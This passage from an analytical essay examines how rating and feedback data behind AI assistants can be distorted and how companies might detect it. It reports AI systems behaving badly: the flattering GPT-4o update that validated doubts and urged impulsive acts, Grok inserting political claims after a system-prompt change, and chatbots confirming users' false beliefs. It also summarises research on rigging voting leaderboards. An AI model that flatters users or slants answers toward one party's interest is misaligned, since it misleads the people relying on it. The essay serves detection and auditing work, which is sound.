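where v is the true value of the result to the user on the rating scale, b is bias and ε is random noise. Bias is anything that consistently pushes ratings up or down without changing the value, such as flattery, an inflated prediction on the screen or a batch of false ratings. Averaging many ratings removes the noise but leaves the bias, so

change in average rating = change in value + change in bias.

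The company sees only the recorded rating, which combines a hotel's value to guests with any bias from false ratings. Suppose honest guests would give the chain's hotel 3.50 stars and the better hotel 3.55. The chain adds false five-star ratings until they make up 20% of its hotel's ratings, which raises the recorded average to 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.80. The assistant then switches to recommending the chain's hotel. If the company judges the assistant by the recorded ratings of the hotels it recommends, it sees a rise from 3.55 to 3.80. That 0.25 rise is a 0.30 increase in bias minus a 0.05 loss in value.

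Training can raise bias even when nobody adds false ratings, because it favours whatever scores well. Imagine that a developer tries many versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest average rating. Let V be the variance of value across the versions, B the variance of bias and C their covariance, which is negative if versions with more bias tend to have less value. If value and bias are jointly normal, then for each point by which the winner's rating exceeds the average, its value exceeds the average by

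(V + C) / (V + B + 2C)

on average, and bias accounts for the rest.

| Relation between value and bias (invented figures) | V | B | C | Value per point of rating | Bias per point of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, bias varies less | 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Unrelated, both vary equally | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Opposed, bias varies more | 1 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | +1.25 |

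When value and bias are unrelated, a higher rating reflects a real improvement but overstates it. Value falls as ratings rise only when C is below −V, which requires bias to vary more than value does. A rising score is therefore decent evidence of improvement where raters can judge quality, but poor evidence where looking good is easier than being good. It was poor evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where evaluators approved more answers although correctness barely rose, and perhaps also in OpenAI's A/B tests, where users liked the flattering GPT-4o update.

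A second score helps only if it has a different bias. Suppose a fraction λ of the bias in the training ratings also affects the second score. In the bottom row of the table, the second score changes by −0.25 + 1.25λ for each one-point rise in the training rating. If λ is above 0.2, both scores rise even though users are worse off.

### Who rates and who leaves

Raters seldom resemble everyone else, because most people never press either button and some of those who dislike a service stop using it. The model so far does not account for this difference.

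The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to declining quality in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He pointed out that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and they are often the ones who would have complained most effectively. Competing firms may also pick up each other's disappointed customers, so no firm's total number of customers falls.

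Dissatisfied users who leave can hide a decline in quality, even from a survey that everyone answers. Suppose 10 of a service's 100 users are dissatisfied, so a survey finds 90% satisfied. Quality then drops, the number of dissatisfied users doubles to 20, and 10 of them leave. Of the 90 who remain, 80 are satisfied, so the survey result falls by only one point, to 89%. Retention figures would reveal the problem, unless 10 new users replaced the ones who left.

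Selection can also lower scores, because angry people may be more eager to rate than contented ones. A constant bias has little effect when a company compares this month's score with last month's, but the comparison becomes unreliable if the mix of raters changes at the same time as the service.

Both of Hirschman's responses, exit and voice, depend on customers noticing that something is wrong, and the traveller in the invented example hasn't noticed. Exit and voice are more relevant to users who realise only later that a service has let them down, though some of them never go back to say so.

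### Approval of conversations that may mislead

A study of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, offers the best available look at what thumbs-up ratings miss on a real service. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest for their potential to distort three things:

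- **Beliefs**, as when the chatbot confirms a user's theory that the neighbours are spying on him.
- **Value judgments**, as when a user lets the chatbot decide whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Actions**, as when the chatbot scripts a personal message and the user sends it word for word.

Sharma and colleagues graded potential rather than actual harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values. According to Anthropic, severe cases appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

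The ratings came from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% received a thumbs-up. The rate was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they checked.

When users appeared to have acted on what the chatbot told them, approval fell well below the baseline for value judgments and actions, where users wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval stayed above the baseline for beliefs, so people who had apparently adopted a false belief were still pleased with the conversation that encouraged it.

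The drop in ratings may partly reflect how the classifier found these cases. It often recognised a distorted action by the user's expression of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give poor ratings. The classifier would miss someone who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation. The result for value judgments may also rest on few cases, since the classifier found none in the 1.5 million December conversations. The result for beliefs is more informative because the classifier could identify those cases without any sign of regret.

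In the same sample, monthly approval rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while the proportion of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential also increased. These interactions can explain only a little of the rise because they remained below 10% of the total. Even if a tenth of all interactions had received 100% approval instead of 80%, the overall rate would have been only 2 points higher. Better models are a more likely explanation for most of the rise. But a manager who saw only the approval figures would not have known that the riskier conversations were becoming more common.

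One further experiment suggests that training does not always make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited distorting answers and generated 32 responses to each. They then had a preference model (also called a reward model) choose the best response from larger and larger sets. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to select responses did not change the rate of distorting ones much, so it neither amplified nor corrected the bias in users' ratings.

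None of this is signal capture, because no interested party distorted the ratings. Users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and some may prefer to hand over a decision, in which case a thumbs-up is accurate. The study shows that sincere users can approve of conversations independently graded as risky. Because these users never saw a more careful answer, we don't know how they would have rated one.

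### Trust scores and dismissed ads

Companies also use measures meant to capture more than a reaction to one answer. OpenAI relied on two of them when it introduced ads to ChatGPT in February 2026. A 26 March update to its *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026; Romanian for "Testing ads in ChatGPT") reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates. OpenAI described these as positive signals that supported expanding the pilot beyond the United States.

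OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also says that it always labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer, and that advertisers cannot see users' conversations. If this is true, the ads are quite different from the hidden steering in the bookshop experiment, and there is no obvious reason for trust in the answers to fall.

The update does not define the trust metrics, give their values or describe a comparison group. If OpenAI compared users who saw ads with a random group who did not, and the groups were large, its result is good evidence that labelled ads have not damaged trust so far. Comparing averages before and after the launch would be weaker evidence. According to gentic.news, OpenAI showed ads to fewer than 20% of eligible users on any given day. If that is right, a 5-point fall in trust among people who saw an ad that day could appear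 as a fall of less than 1 point across all eligible users.

Trust and dismissal figures could reveal:

- whether visible ads annoy people enough to make them close the ads;
- whether many users have come to suspect ChatGPT's motives;
- whether a change in the format or frequency of ads has made either problem worse.

They could not reveal:

- whether a commercial interest affects answers in a way that users do not notice;
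- whether an advertiser, or anyone else, has distorted the preference data behind the answers;
- whether users would have been better off with a product that neither the ad nor the answer mentioned.

This is not evidence that ads influence ChatGPT's answers. Trust would probably hold steady whether the answers were independent of ads or were influenced in ways nobody could detect. Outside researchers can examine the answers directly instead of asking users how much they trust them.

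Later reports suggest that users are dismissing ads less often. EMARKETER's *OpenAI makes its case for ChatGPT ads at Cannes Lions* cites Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, as saying that the number of users who close ads has fallen 50% since February. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026) describes the change as a fall in the dismissal rate, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for relevance.

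More relevant ads are a plausible explanation, but OpenAI also uses the ads people hide to choose which ads they see later, so the dismissal rate is partly a training signal. A system that stops showing people the kinds of ads they close will reduce dismissals even if the remaining ads are no more useful. People may also have learned to ignore ads instead of closing them.

Selection is another possible explanation, because users who dislike ads can pay for an ad-free plan or turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 100 users dismiss 30% of the ads they see and the other 90 dismiss 1%. The average dismissal rate is 3.9%. If seven of the ten annoyed users opt out, the average among the remaining 93 falls by half, to about 1.9%, without any ad becoming more relevant. OpenAI could easily rule out this explanation by following the same users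 over time.

### Leaderboards built on votes

Public leaderboards look more independent than a company's own scores. Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, hides the models' names from voters and turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike the hotel guest, each voter also sees an alternative.

The independence is only partial, because developers can also train on these votes, as Wen and colleagues did. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that leading developers use such platforms to design and evaluate models. If false votes enter both the training data and the ranking, a higher rank is not evidence that the votes were sound.

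The top positions can also depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched several datasets for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change first place.

| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
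| Webdev Arena, web design | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, answers with web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, judgments by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 surprisingly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 and took first place.

This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. It is also stronger evidence that the two leading models were close than that the ranking was badly wrong. Basketball rankings are fragile in the same way, and people don't take that as evidence that the games were fixed. MT-bench was much less fragile, perhaps because it used expert judges and 80 carefully chosen questions. It also compared only six models, which may have left larger gaps between them.

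Deliberate distortion takes more votes, but not always many more. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated from simulations that 696 votes would lift the second-ranked model on Chatbot Arena to first place, and that 3,127 would do the same for the fifth-ranked model. Casting the 696 votes would have taken about 45,000 prompts, because voters cannot choose which models answer them. The researchers worked with Chatbot Arena, whose operators knew of no real attempts at the time. The site already had bot protection and limits on rapid voting, and was adding defences such as a login.

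Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured larger shifts in a public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Individual techniques raised a model by up to 15 or 20 places. Combining two techniques raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models gained more than ten places that way. Fewer than 2% of the votes could raise a model by two or three places. Some gains did not require anyone to vote against their honest opinion, so a search for dishonest votes would not find every distortion.

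Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed to shift a leaderboard grows roughly in line with the size of its dataset. On LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test any live ranking. They also tried a defence that gives less weight to wins by weaker models. Against one manipulation technique, it cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but left the average gain at just under three.

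Even an untouched leaderboard would be poor at detecting the distortion in the invented example. Suppose 1% of votes concern hotels, and the captured assistant wins 45% of those comparisons against an equally good rival and 50% of all others. Its overall share of wins falls from 50% to 49.95%. By the same conventions as before, detecting that drop would take nearly 8 million votes on this one assistant, more than Fleisig and colleagues' figure of 5 million for all the models on the text leaderboard. A separate ranking for hotel questions would need only about 800 votes to detect the 5-point drop, provided voters could tell which hotel was better.

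### Combining metrics

Most companies don't rely on a single score. They also track refunds, repeat use, completed tasks and many other measures, so it may seem unlikely that a distortion could escape all of them.

Averaging more metrics reduces the effect of their independent errors. If ten metrics each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.32. But if all ten also share a bias of 0.3, the average has the same bias. With a hundred such metrics, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 but the bias remains, so the company becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

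A useful check must therefore be independent of the distorted source and able to detect the loss in question, which many independent metrics cannot do.

| Metric | Can false hotel ratings directly distort it? | Does the hidden $10 loss affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ratings of recommended hotels | Yes | Slightly, but false ratings can hide it |
| Survey of guests who really stayed | No | Slightly |
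| Refunds | No | Hardly |
| Repeat use | No | Slightly |
| Completed bookings | No | Hardly |
| Separate assessment of price and quality against other available hotels | No | Yes |

Refunds appear in payment records, which the chain cannot alter by writing reviews. Refunds are good evidence about dirty rooms and double charges, but a guest who liked her room has no reason to ask for one.

Repeat use is also hard for the chain to fake at scale, and it reflects what people do rather than what they say. But the traveller came out $30 ahead, so she will probably use the assistant again. People also return out of habit, or because a rival would have to learn their tastes. And repeat use stops being an independent check if the company trains the assistant to increase it.

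Task success depends on who defines it. If users judge it, the metric is another user rating. If a completed booking counts as success, the captured assistant succeeds every time it books someone into the chain's hotel. A developer can check a coding assistant by running tests, and neither the user's opinion nor an outsider's false ratings can affect the results. A similar test for hotels would have to compare the recommended room with the others available that night.

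A company can learn more from its existing metrics by comparing them than by averaging them. In the example with false five-star ratings, the recorded rating of recommended hotels rises by 0.25 stars, while the rating in a survey of guests who actually stayed there falls by 0.05. The average of the two changes is a reassuring rise of 0.10, but the difference is 0.30, which is the bias that the false ratings added.

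## When users do notice, and what their silence shows

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed within days a fault that OpenAI's automated evaluations and its trial on real users had missed. This counts against the argument that distorted preference data escapes user complaints, because complaints revealed the fault after satisfaction metrics had failed to.

### The GPT-4o update

The fault came with an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger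 and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. Automated evaluations of subjects such as maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but its release process didn't include a test for it. It released the model because of the good scores, despite the unease of a few testers.

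The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked "everyone who's spoken up".

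OpenAI says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show this behaviour in enough detail. Scale may also have mattered, because an A/B test compares averages, while public complaints depend on how many people are annoyed and whether they see each other's examples. Suppose one user in 10,000 is irritated enough to post an example online. A test on 20,000 people would produce two posts, which nobody would connect. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full release would produce 50,000 posts, even if the average user was just as pleased as in the test.

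The episode supports the argument's conclusion about metrics, since steady or rising scores were weak evidence that the feedback was sound. But it undermines the conclusion about complaints. People objected when the model flattered everyone, so a lack of complaints would have been good evidence that it wasn't doing so. OpenAI does not say how much of what it saw that weekend came from complaints and how much from its own monitoring, so the case shows that users helped reveal the fault, but not that they would have been enough alone.

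The flattery was also an accident, so nobody was trying to hide it. A hotel chain that stood to gain from distorting the data and wanted to stay unnoticed would be unlikely to choose a distortion that made every reply flattering.

### An instruction that showed up in the wrong place

Less than three weeks later, somebody did try to push a chatbot towards a particular answer. The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which replies to posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

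Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa even when people had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. 404 Media gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. The problem lasted a few hours, and xAI published its explanation the next day. The company said that an unauthorised change had bypassed its review process and promised further checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

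This change altered instructions rather than preference data, so it was not signal capture either. As in signal capture, though, whoever made it wanted a certain output regardless of what users had asked for. People caught it mainly because it spilled over into unrelated conversations. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which covers a later incident, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, which makes such spillover unsurprising.

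If the instruction had affected only people who asked about South African politics, the baseball podcast would have got its statistics, and the people affected would have received slanted but on-topic answers. Some would have objected, but many could not have told the slant apart from the chatbot's usual opinion.

### Products with bought reviews

Fake reviews on Amazon are closer to signal capture, because an interested party distorts the ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and then got a refund from the seller. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid the recruit an average of $6.24 in cash.

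Recruiting reviewers worked in the short run. The average of each week's new ratings rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5, the number of new reviews roughly doubled, and estimated sales went from about 16 units a week to 20. Sellers also cut prices and advertised more during these campaigns, so the rise in sales alone does not prove that the reviews caused it. But in March 2020 Amazon suddenly deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers who happened to start recruiting around then gained hardly any extra reviews, and their products sold significantly worse than those of sellers who recruited at other times.

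Buyers did eventually notice. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the average weekly rating fell below its level when they started, and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their sellers started buying reviews, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after the sellers stopped.

Part of that change is arithmetic. If a product gets ten honest reviews a week and one of them has one star, buying ten five-star reviews a week cuts the one-star share from 10% to 5%. The share returns to 10% when the buying stops, although customers are no less happy. This can't explain why ratings ended up lower than before the campaign, unless earlier campaigns that the researchers did not see had already inflated them. Disappointed customers are the more likely explanation, and a text analysis found that the later one-star reviews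 focused more on product quality.

He and colleagues warn that ratings are an imperfect guide to welfare, since people may give one star to drag an inflated average back down. In the abstract of the 2021 version, they concluded that rating inflation was mostly used for low-quality products and was "deceiving and harming consumers". In the 2022 abstract, they kept the claim about low-quality products but dropped the one about deceiving and harming consumers.

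The scheme's costs help explain why poor products dominate. On every bought review, a seller loses the cost of making the item, plus fees and tax. The researchers calculate that a $25 product that costs $15 to make needs about 2.4 extra sales to pay for one such review, while one that costs $20 to make needs about 8.1. Bought reviews are therefore most profitable for cheaply made goods, which are also the most likely to break.

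Even here, buyers complained only after the sales had been made. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but it took more than 100 days on average to delete one, and many campaigns lasted less than a month. A buyer can also complain that her humidifier leaks without knowing about the Facebook group or the better humidifier further down the page. If the seller had used the same trick for a humidifier that worked well but was slightly worse than its rival, she would have had no leak to report.

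### What made these cases visible

Four features helped people to notice.

| Feature | GPT-4o update | Grok's prompt | Bought reviews | Invented hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | Yes, within two days | Yes, overnight | Partly | Not if the distortion was there from the start |
| Oddity that anyone can read in the output | Yes | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Many people see the same thing | Yes | Yes, in public replies | Yes, on one product page | No, each guest gets her own suggestion |
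| Poor quality shows in use | Sometimes | Not needed | Yes | No, the room is fine |

When answers change suddenly, users can compare today's with last week's, but a slow decline makes that comparison less useful. Users also don't need to see a better reply to recognize an odd one, such as an answer about South Africa to a question about baseball.

Users recognize a pattern more easily when they see the same thing happen to others. One person who gets a fawning reply may take it for a fluke, but a hundred screenshots of similar replies are hard to dismiss. Travel recommendations vary with the city, the dates and the budget, so two guests who both end up in the chain's hotels have little reason to think their cases are connected.

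The distortion in the hotel example has none of the four features, but that example was built to make a point, and real distortions may often be clumsier. We can't tell how often from the three real cases, since we know about them only because people noticed them. The total number of distortions could be three or three hundred. The cases do show which kinds of distortion users are likely to complain about.

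### How much a quiet month is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far silence should change one's mind. Let "quiet" mean a month in which complaints do not rise. Then

P(captured, given quiet) = P(quiet, given captured) × P(captured) / P(quiet).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst puts the probability of capture at 10% before looking at complaints. If the system is clean, complaints stay flat 97% of the time and rise the other 3% because of unrelated problems, such as an outage.

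If a subtle distortion leaves complaints flat 90% of the time, the chance that the system is captured and the month is quiet is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090. The chance that the system is clean and the month is quiet is 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873. After a quiet month, the probability of capture is therefore 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.873), or about 9.3%. For a conspicuous distortion that leaves complaints flat only 20% of the time, the probability is 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.873), or about 2.2%.

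| Distortion | Complaints stay flat | Probability of capture after a quiet month | Probability of capture after a rise in complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 90% | 9.3% | 27% |
| Conspicuous | 20% | 2.2% | 75% |

So silence is good evidence against a conspicuous distortion but almost no evidence against a subtle one. A rise in complaints is worth investigating in both cases, as the last column shows. Even for a subtle distortion, it nearly triples the probability of capture, because clean systems seldom produce such a rise.

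An analyst usually won't know which sort of distortion to expect. Suppose the initial 10% risk is split evenly between a subtle distortion and a conspicuous one. A month without complaints lowers the total to about 5.9%, with 4.8 points for the subtle distortion and 1.1 for the conspicuous one. The overall risk has fallen by two-fifths, which is reassuring, but most of the remaining risk is from the subtle distortion, which further silence can't rule out.

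A year without complaints may be little more evidence than a month without them, because the months are not independent. Guests who could not see the other hotel in January still cannot see it in June, so whatever kept them quiet the first time will probably keep them quiet again. Twelve quiet months in a row would lower the probability of a subtle distortion from 10% to about 4.3% only if each month were an independent test.

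In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 89.3% of readers reported no bias in the neutral chatbot, and 85.4% reported none in the covertly persuasive one. If the initial probability of covert persuasion is 10%, one reader who reports no bias lowers it to 9.6%. For the openly persuasive chatbot, where 77.7% reported no bias, one such report lowers the probability from 10% to 8.8%. A shop could learn much more from thousands of answers than from one, provided it also knew the rate for a neutral chatbot, but most companies have no such baseline.

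People convinced that a system is captured would also be wrong to treat silence as a sign of how well the capture works. In the example, silence never raises the probability of capture. It could do so only if a captured system drew fewer complaints than a clean one, perhaps because it flattered users out of complaining. That is possible, since users gave above-average approval to the Claude conversations with the most potential to distort their beliefs, but someone would have to show it for the system in question.

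### A quarrel about silence in political science

Political scientists had much the same dispute about citizens who do not protest. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, first published in 1974, describes how it began with Robert Dahl's study of who got their way in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Dahl recorded who proposed the policies the city adopted and who blocked other proposals, and found that different people prevailed on different issues. He and like-minded scholars became known as pluralists because they concluded that no single elite ran the city.

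Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also keep an issue from coming to a decision. They still looked for grievances, including ones that had never reached the political system. If a researcher could find none, Bachrach and Baratz presumed that people agreed with how things were.

Lukes rejected that presumption. In his view, the most effective use of power is to stop grievances from forming by shaping people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences". People may then accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural and unchangeable, or have come to value it. He argued that anyone who equates a lack of grievances with genuine agreement rules out manipulated agreement by definition.

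Two of Lukes's three reasons have close counterparts in the hotel example. The guest can't imagine the alternative because she has never heard of the other hotel, and after years of noisy rooms she may think noise is natural at her price. The remaining reason, that people come to value what they get, is preference change, which the definition of signal capture excludes. The argument about complaints therefore assumes only that people can be ignorant of what they are missing, which is much easier to accept than Lukes's assumption that they can be mistaken about what they want.

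The pluralists had a good reply. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event that happens, infinitely many do not, so researchers need some way to decide which non-events matter. He thought it reasonable to study outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but illegitimate for an outsider to choose outcomes in which residents showed no interest. If analysts can assign "real" interests to people and attribute every disagreement to false consciousness, no evidence could prove the analysts wrong. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people fail to act as a theory of their interests predicts, we can't tell from the theory whether somebody exercised power over them or the theory is mistaken.

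If complaints count as evidence of signal capture and silence doesn't count against it, a critic may fairly ask what evidence would refute it. A hotel chain's rivals could accuse any assistant that recommends its hotels of signal capture, and cite satisfied guests as proof that the distortion is subtle.

Lukes answered that the difficulty of showing that someone has exercised power doesn't prove that nobody has. But he accepted that anyone who makes such a claim has to support both a counterfactual, meaning what people would have thought or done otherwise, and the mechanism that prevented them from doing it. An open conflict provides the counterfactual, since each side has said what it wants. When there is no conflict, the claim needs other evidence.

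His main example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. US Steel dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. According to one campaigner, US Steel's executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way, so there was never a fight for anyone to join. East Chicago suggests what Gary might have done without a dominant company, and US Steel's reputation and silence explain how its dominance could have delayed action. It is also reasonable to assume that people would rather not breathe poison, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs.

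A researcher comparing two cities may miss some of the differences between them. Crenson also compared interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that the issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power. Lukes conceded that other cases are harder, particularly where values differ between cultures, and that this sort of evidence is never conclusive. He suggested watching what people do when the pressure on them eases or when they see a chance to escape it.

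### What a claim of capture has to specify

A claim that an interested party has captured a particular system can meet the pluralists' objection if it states:

1. which party distorted the data, and what it gains;
2. which data it distorted, and how this changed what the system offers;
3. what the system would have offered on a named version of the data without the distortion;
4. by which of the users' own wants that option is better, and by roughly how much;
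5. what finding would show that the claim is wrong.

The GPT-4o update fails the first item, so it was not signal capture, however bad the flattery was. The Amazon study does well on the first two items, since sellers advertised for reviewers and the researchers tracked what happened to ratings, search positions and sales. It partly meets the third, because Amazon's mass deletion of reviews showed roughly how some products sold without the extra ones. The study is weakest on the fourth, because He and colleagues say buyers may have overpaid or missed a better product but can't say what each buyer would have bought instead.

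For the travel assistant, a specific claim might be that 20% of the ratings of the chain's hotels are false five-star ratings, that without them the assistant would send a fifth of its users elsewhere, and that the hotels it would choose are worth about $10 more to those users at the same price. Evidence would count against this claim if it showed that removing the suspect ratings didn't change the recommendations, that the ratings came from real guests, or that guests given full and accurate descriptions of both hotels preferred the chain's.

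Polsby's question about which non-events matter is easier to answer here than it was in New Haven. Of all the hotels the guest did not stay in, the relevant one is the hotel the same assistant would have offered her on undistorted data. An audit can supply evidence that complaints do not, because a company can retrain or rerun an assistant on different data, whereas nobody can rerun the history of Gary without US Steel.

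"Undistorted data" can still be defined in more than one way. If three hotel chains have all bought ratings, removing only one chain's false ratings might send the guest to another of the three, while removing all of them might send her to a small independent hotel. Her loss could be $10 by one baseline and $15 by the other, or there could be no loss at all. It also isn't always clear which ratings to remove, since a chain may offer its real guests a free breakfast for a review, and some of them would have given five stars anyway. An accuser who doesn't set the baseline in advance can choose whichever one produces a loss.

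The users' own standards also have to come first. Lukes wrote that people subject to power must identify their own real interests, by choosing under conditions where that power does not affect them. The hotel guest would do this by choosing between the two hotels using descriptions from someone other than the assistant. If most guests still choose the chain's hotel, the claim of signal capture fails. An accuser who replied that the assistant must also have changed what the guests want would be making a separate claim of preference change, which would need its own evidence.

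## Tests that do not wait for complaints

A company can show guests both hotels and let them choose, ask them for a rating after they know more, or give a random group of users an assistant trained on different data. It can also test the ratings directly. Outsiders can run some of these tests, but others depend on the company.

### Showing people the other hotel

If users are quiet because they can't see the better option, the company can show it to them. Before they pay, a random sample of affected guests could be given an independent inspector's descriptions of both hotels, in random order and at the same price. If the hotels are equally attractive, about half the guests will pick each. Under the same statistical conventions used for ratings, about 200 guests are enough to detect a 60–40 split and about 780 to detect a 55–45 split, whereas detecting the drop in the average star rating took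 320,000 ratings. Choices are more sensitive because they depend directly on how much guests lose by not getting the better hotel.

Guests may not be able to judge a $10 difference from a description, in which case they would split evenly even if one hotel were clearly better to stay in. The company could instead book willing guests into one of the two hotels at random and ask them to rate their stay afterwards, but it would then be relying on ratings again and would need about 6,400 guests for each hotel.

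### Asking later and asking newcomers

A later rating helps when the fault becomes apparent over time, as it did for the buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. The hotel guest needs information as well as time. The company could tell her which other hotel was available at the same price and how independent guests had rated it, then ask whether she would make the same booking again.

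This test needs a control group, because people may regret a hotel booking when someone hints that they chose badly. After the debriefing in the bookshop experiment, some readers gave up their books even in neutral chat. Half the guests could hear about the hotel that an assistant with sound data would have picked, and the other half about a random hotel at the same price. If both groups regret their bookings equally often, the regret is not evidence of a distortion.

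To test for adapted expectations, the company can have regular users and people who have never used the assistant rate the same hotel. Suppose newcomers give it 3.3 stars and regular users 3.5. Regular users may have come to expect less, or people who avoid AI assistants may be harder to please. The company can rule out the second explanation by randomly assigning new customers to the existing assistant or a cleaner one from their first booking. If it later sends both groups to the same hotels, any difference in their ratings beyond chance comes from what each group had got used to.

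### What long experiments found

In 2015, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang described a similar design that Google used to study how people get used to advertising. One group of users saw more ads than another for some weeks, and then both groups saw the same ads. If the first group still clicked less, its members had learned to ignore ads. A short experiment would mostly have recorded the extra revenue from showing more ads and missed the later loss of clicks. Google went on to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

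*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of experiments in industry, quotes Hohnhold and colleagues' finding that the learned effects "still increased, even after many weeks of treatment". In a later example it gives from the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year. In another, from YouTube, more varied recommendations raised the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew during an experiment that lasted more than four months.

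People in these experiments could see what they were reacting to, such as a run of poor ads. When people can't see the loss, a long experiment may reveal no more than a short one.

Running a test longer can even make a difference in satisfaction scores harder to detect. In the earlier example of a sudden fall in quality, satisfaction recovered about half of its drop as users' expectations adapted. A test needs four times as many users to detect a difference half as large, so the company should record scores from the first week, not only at the end.

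*SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies usually end long-term holdouts without having learned anything. It recommends one only where there is strong reason to think people will respond differently over time. A large holdout is more useful than a long one for detecting small, hidden losses.

### A holdout with a clean arm

Because a distortion common to both groups cancels out, the holdout needs a clean arm, a group of users whose assistant has learned from data without the suspected distortion. The test would work as follows:

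1. The company decides which ratings are suspect and makes a copy of the data without them.
2. It trains one assistant on that copy and another on the full data minus an equal number of randomly chosen ratings. The two then differ in which ratings they learned from and not in how many.
3. It assigns accounts to the two assistants at random and keeps them there.
4. For every request it runs both assistants, records both recommendations and shows the user only the one from her own arm.
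5. It compares the two arms only where the recommendations differ.
6. It judges the results by a measure that the suspect ratings cannot affect, such as a survey of guests whose stays appear in payment records.
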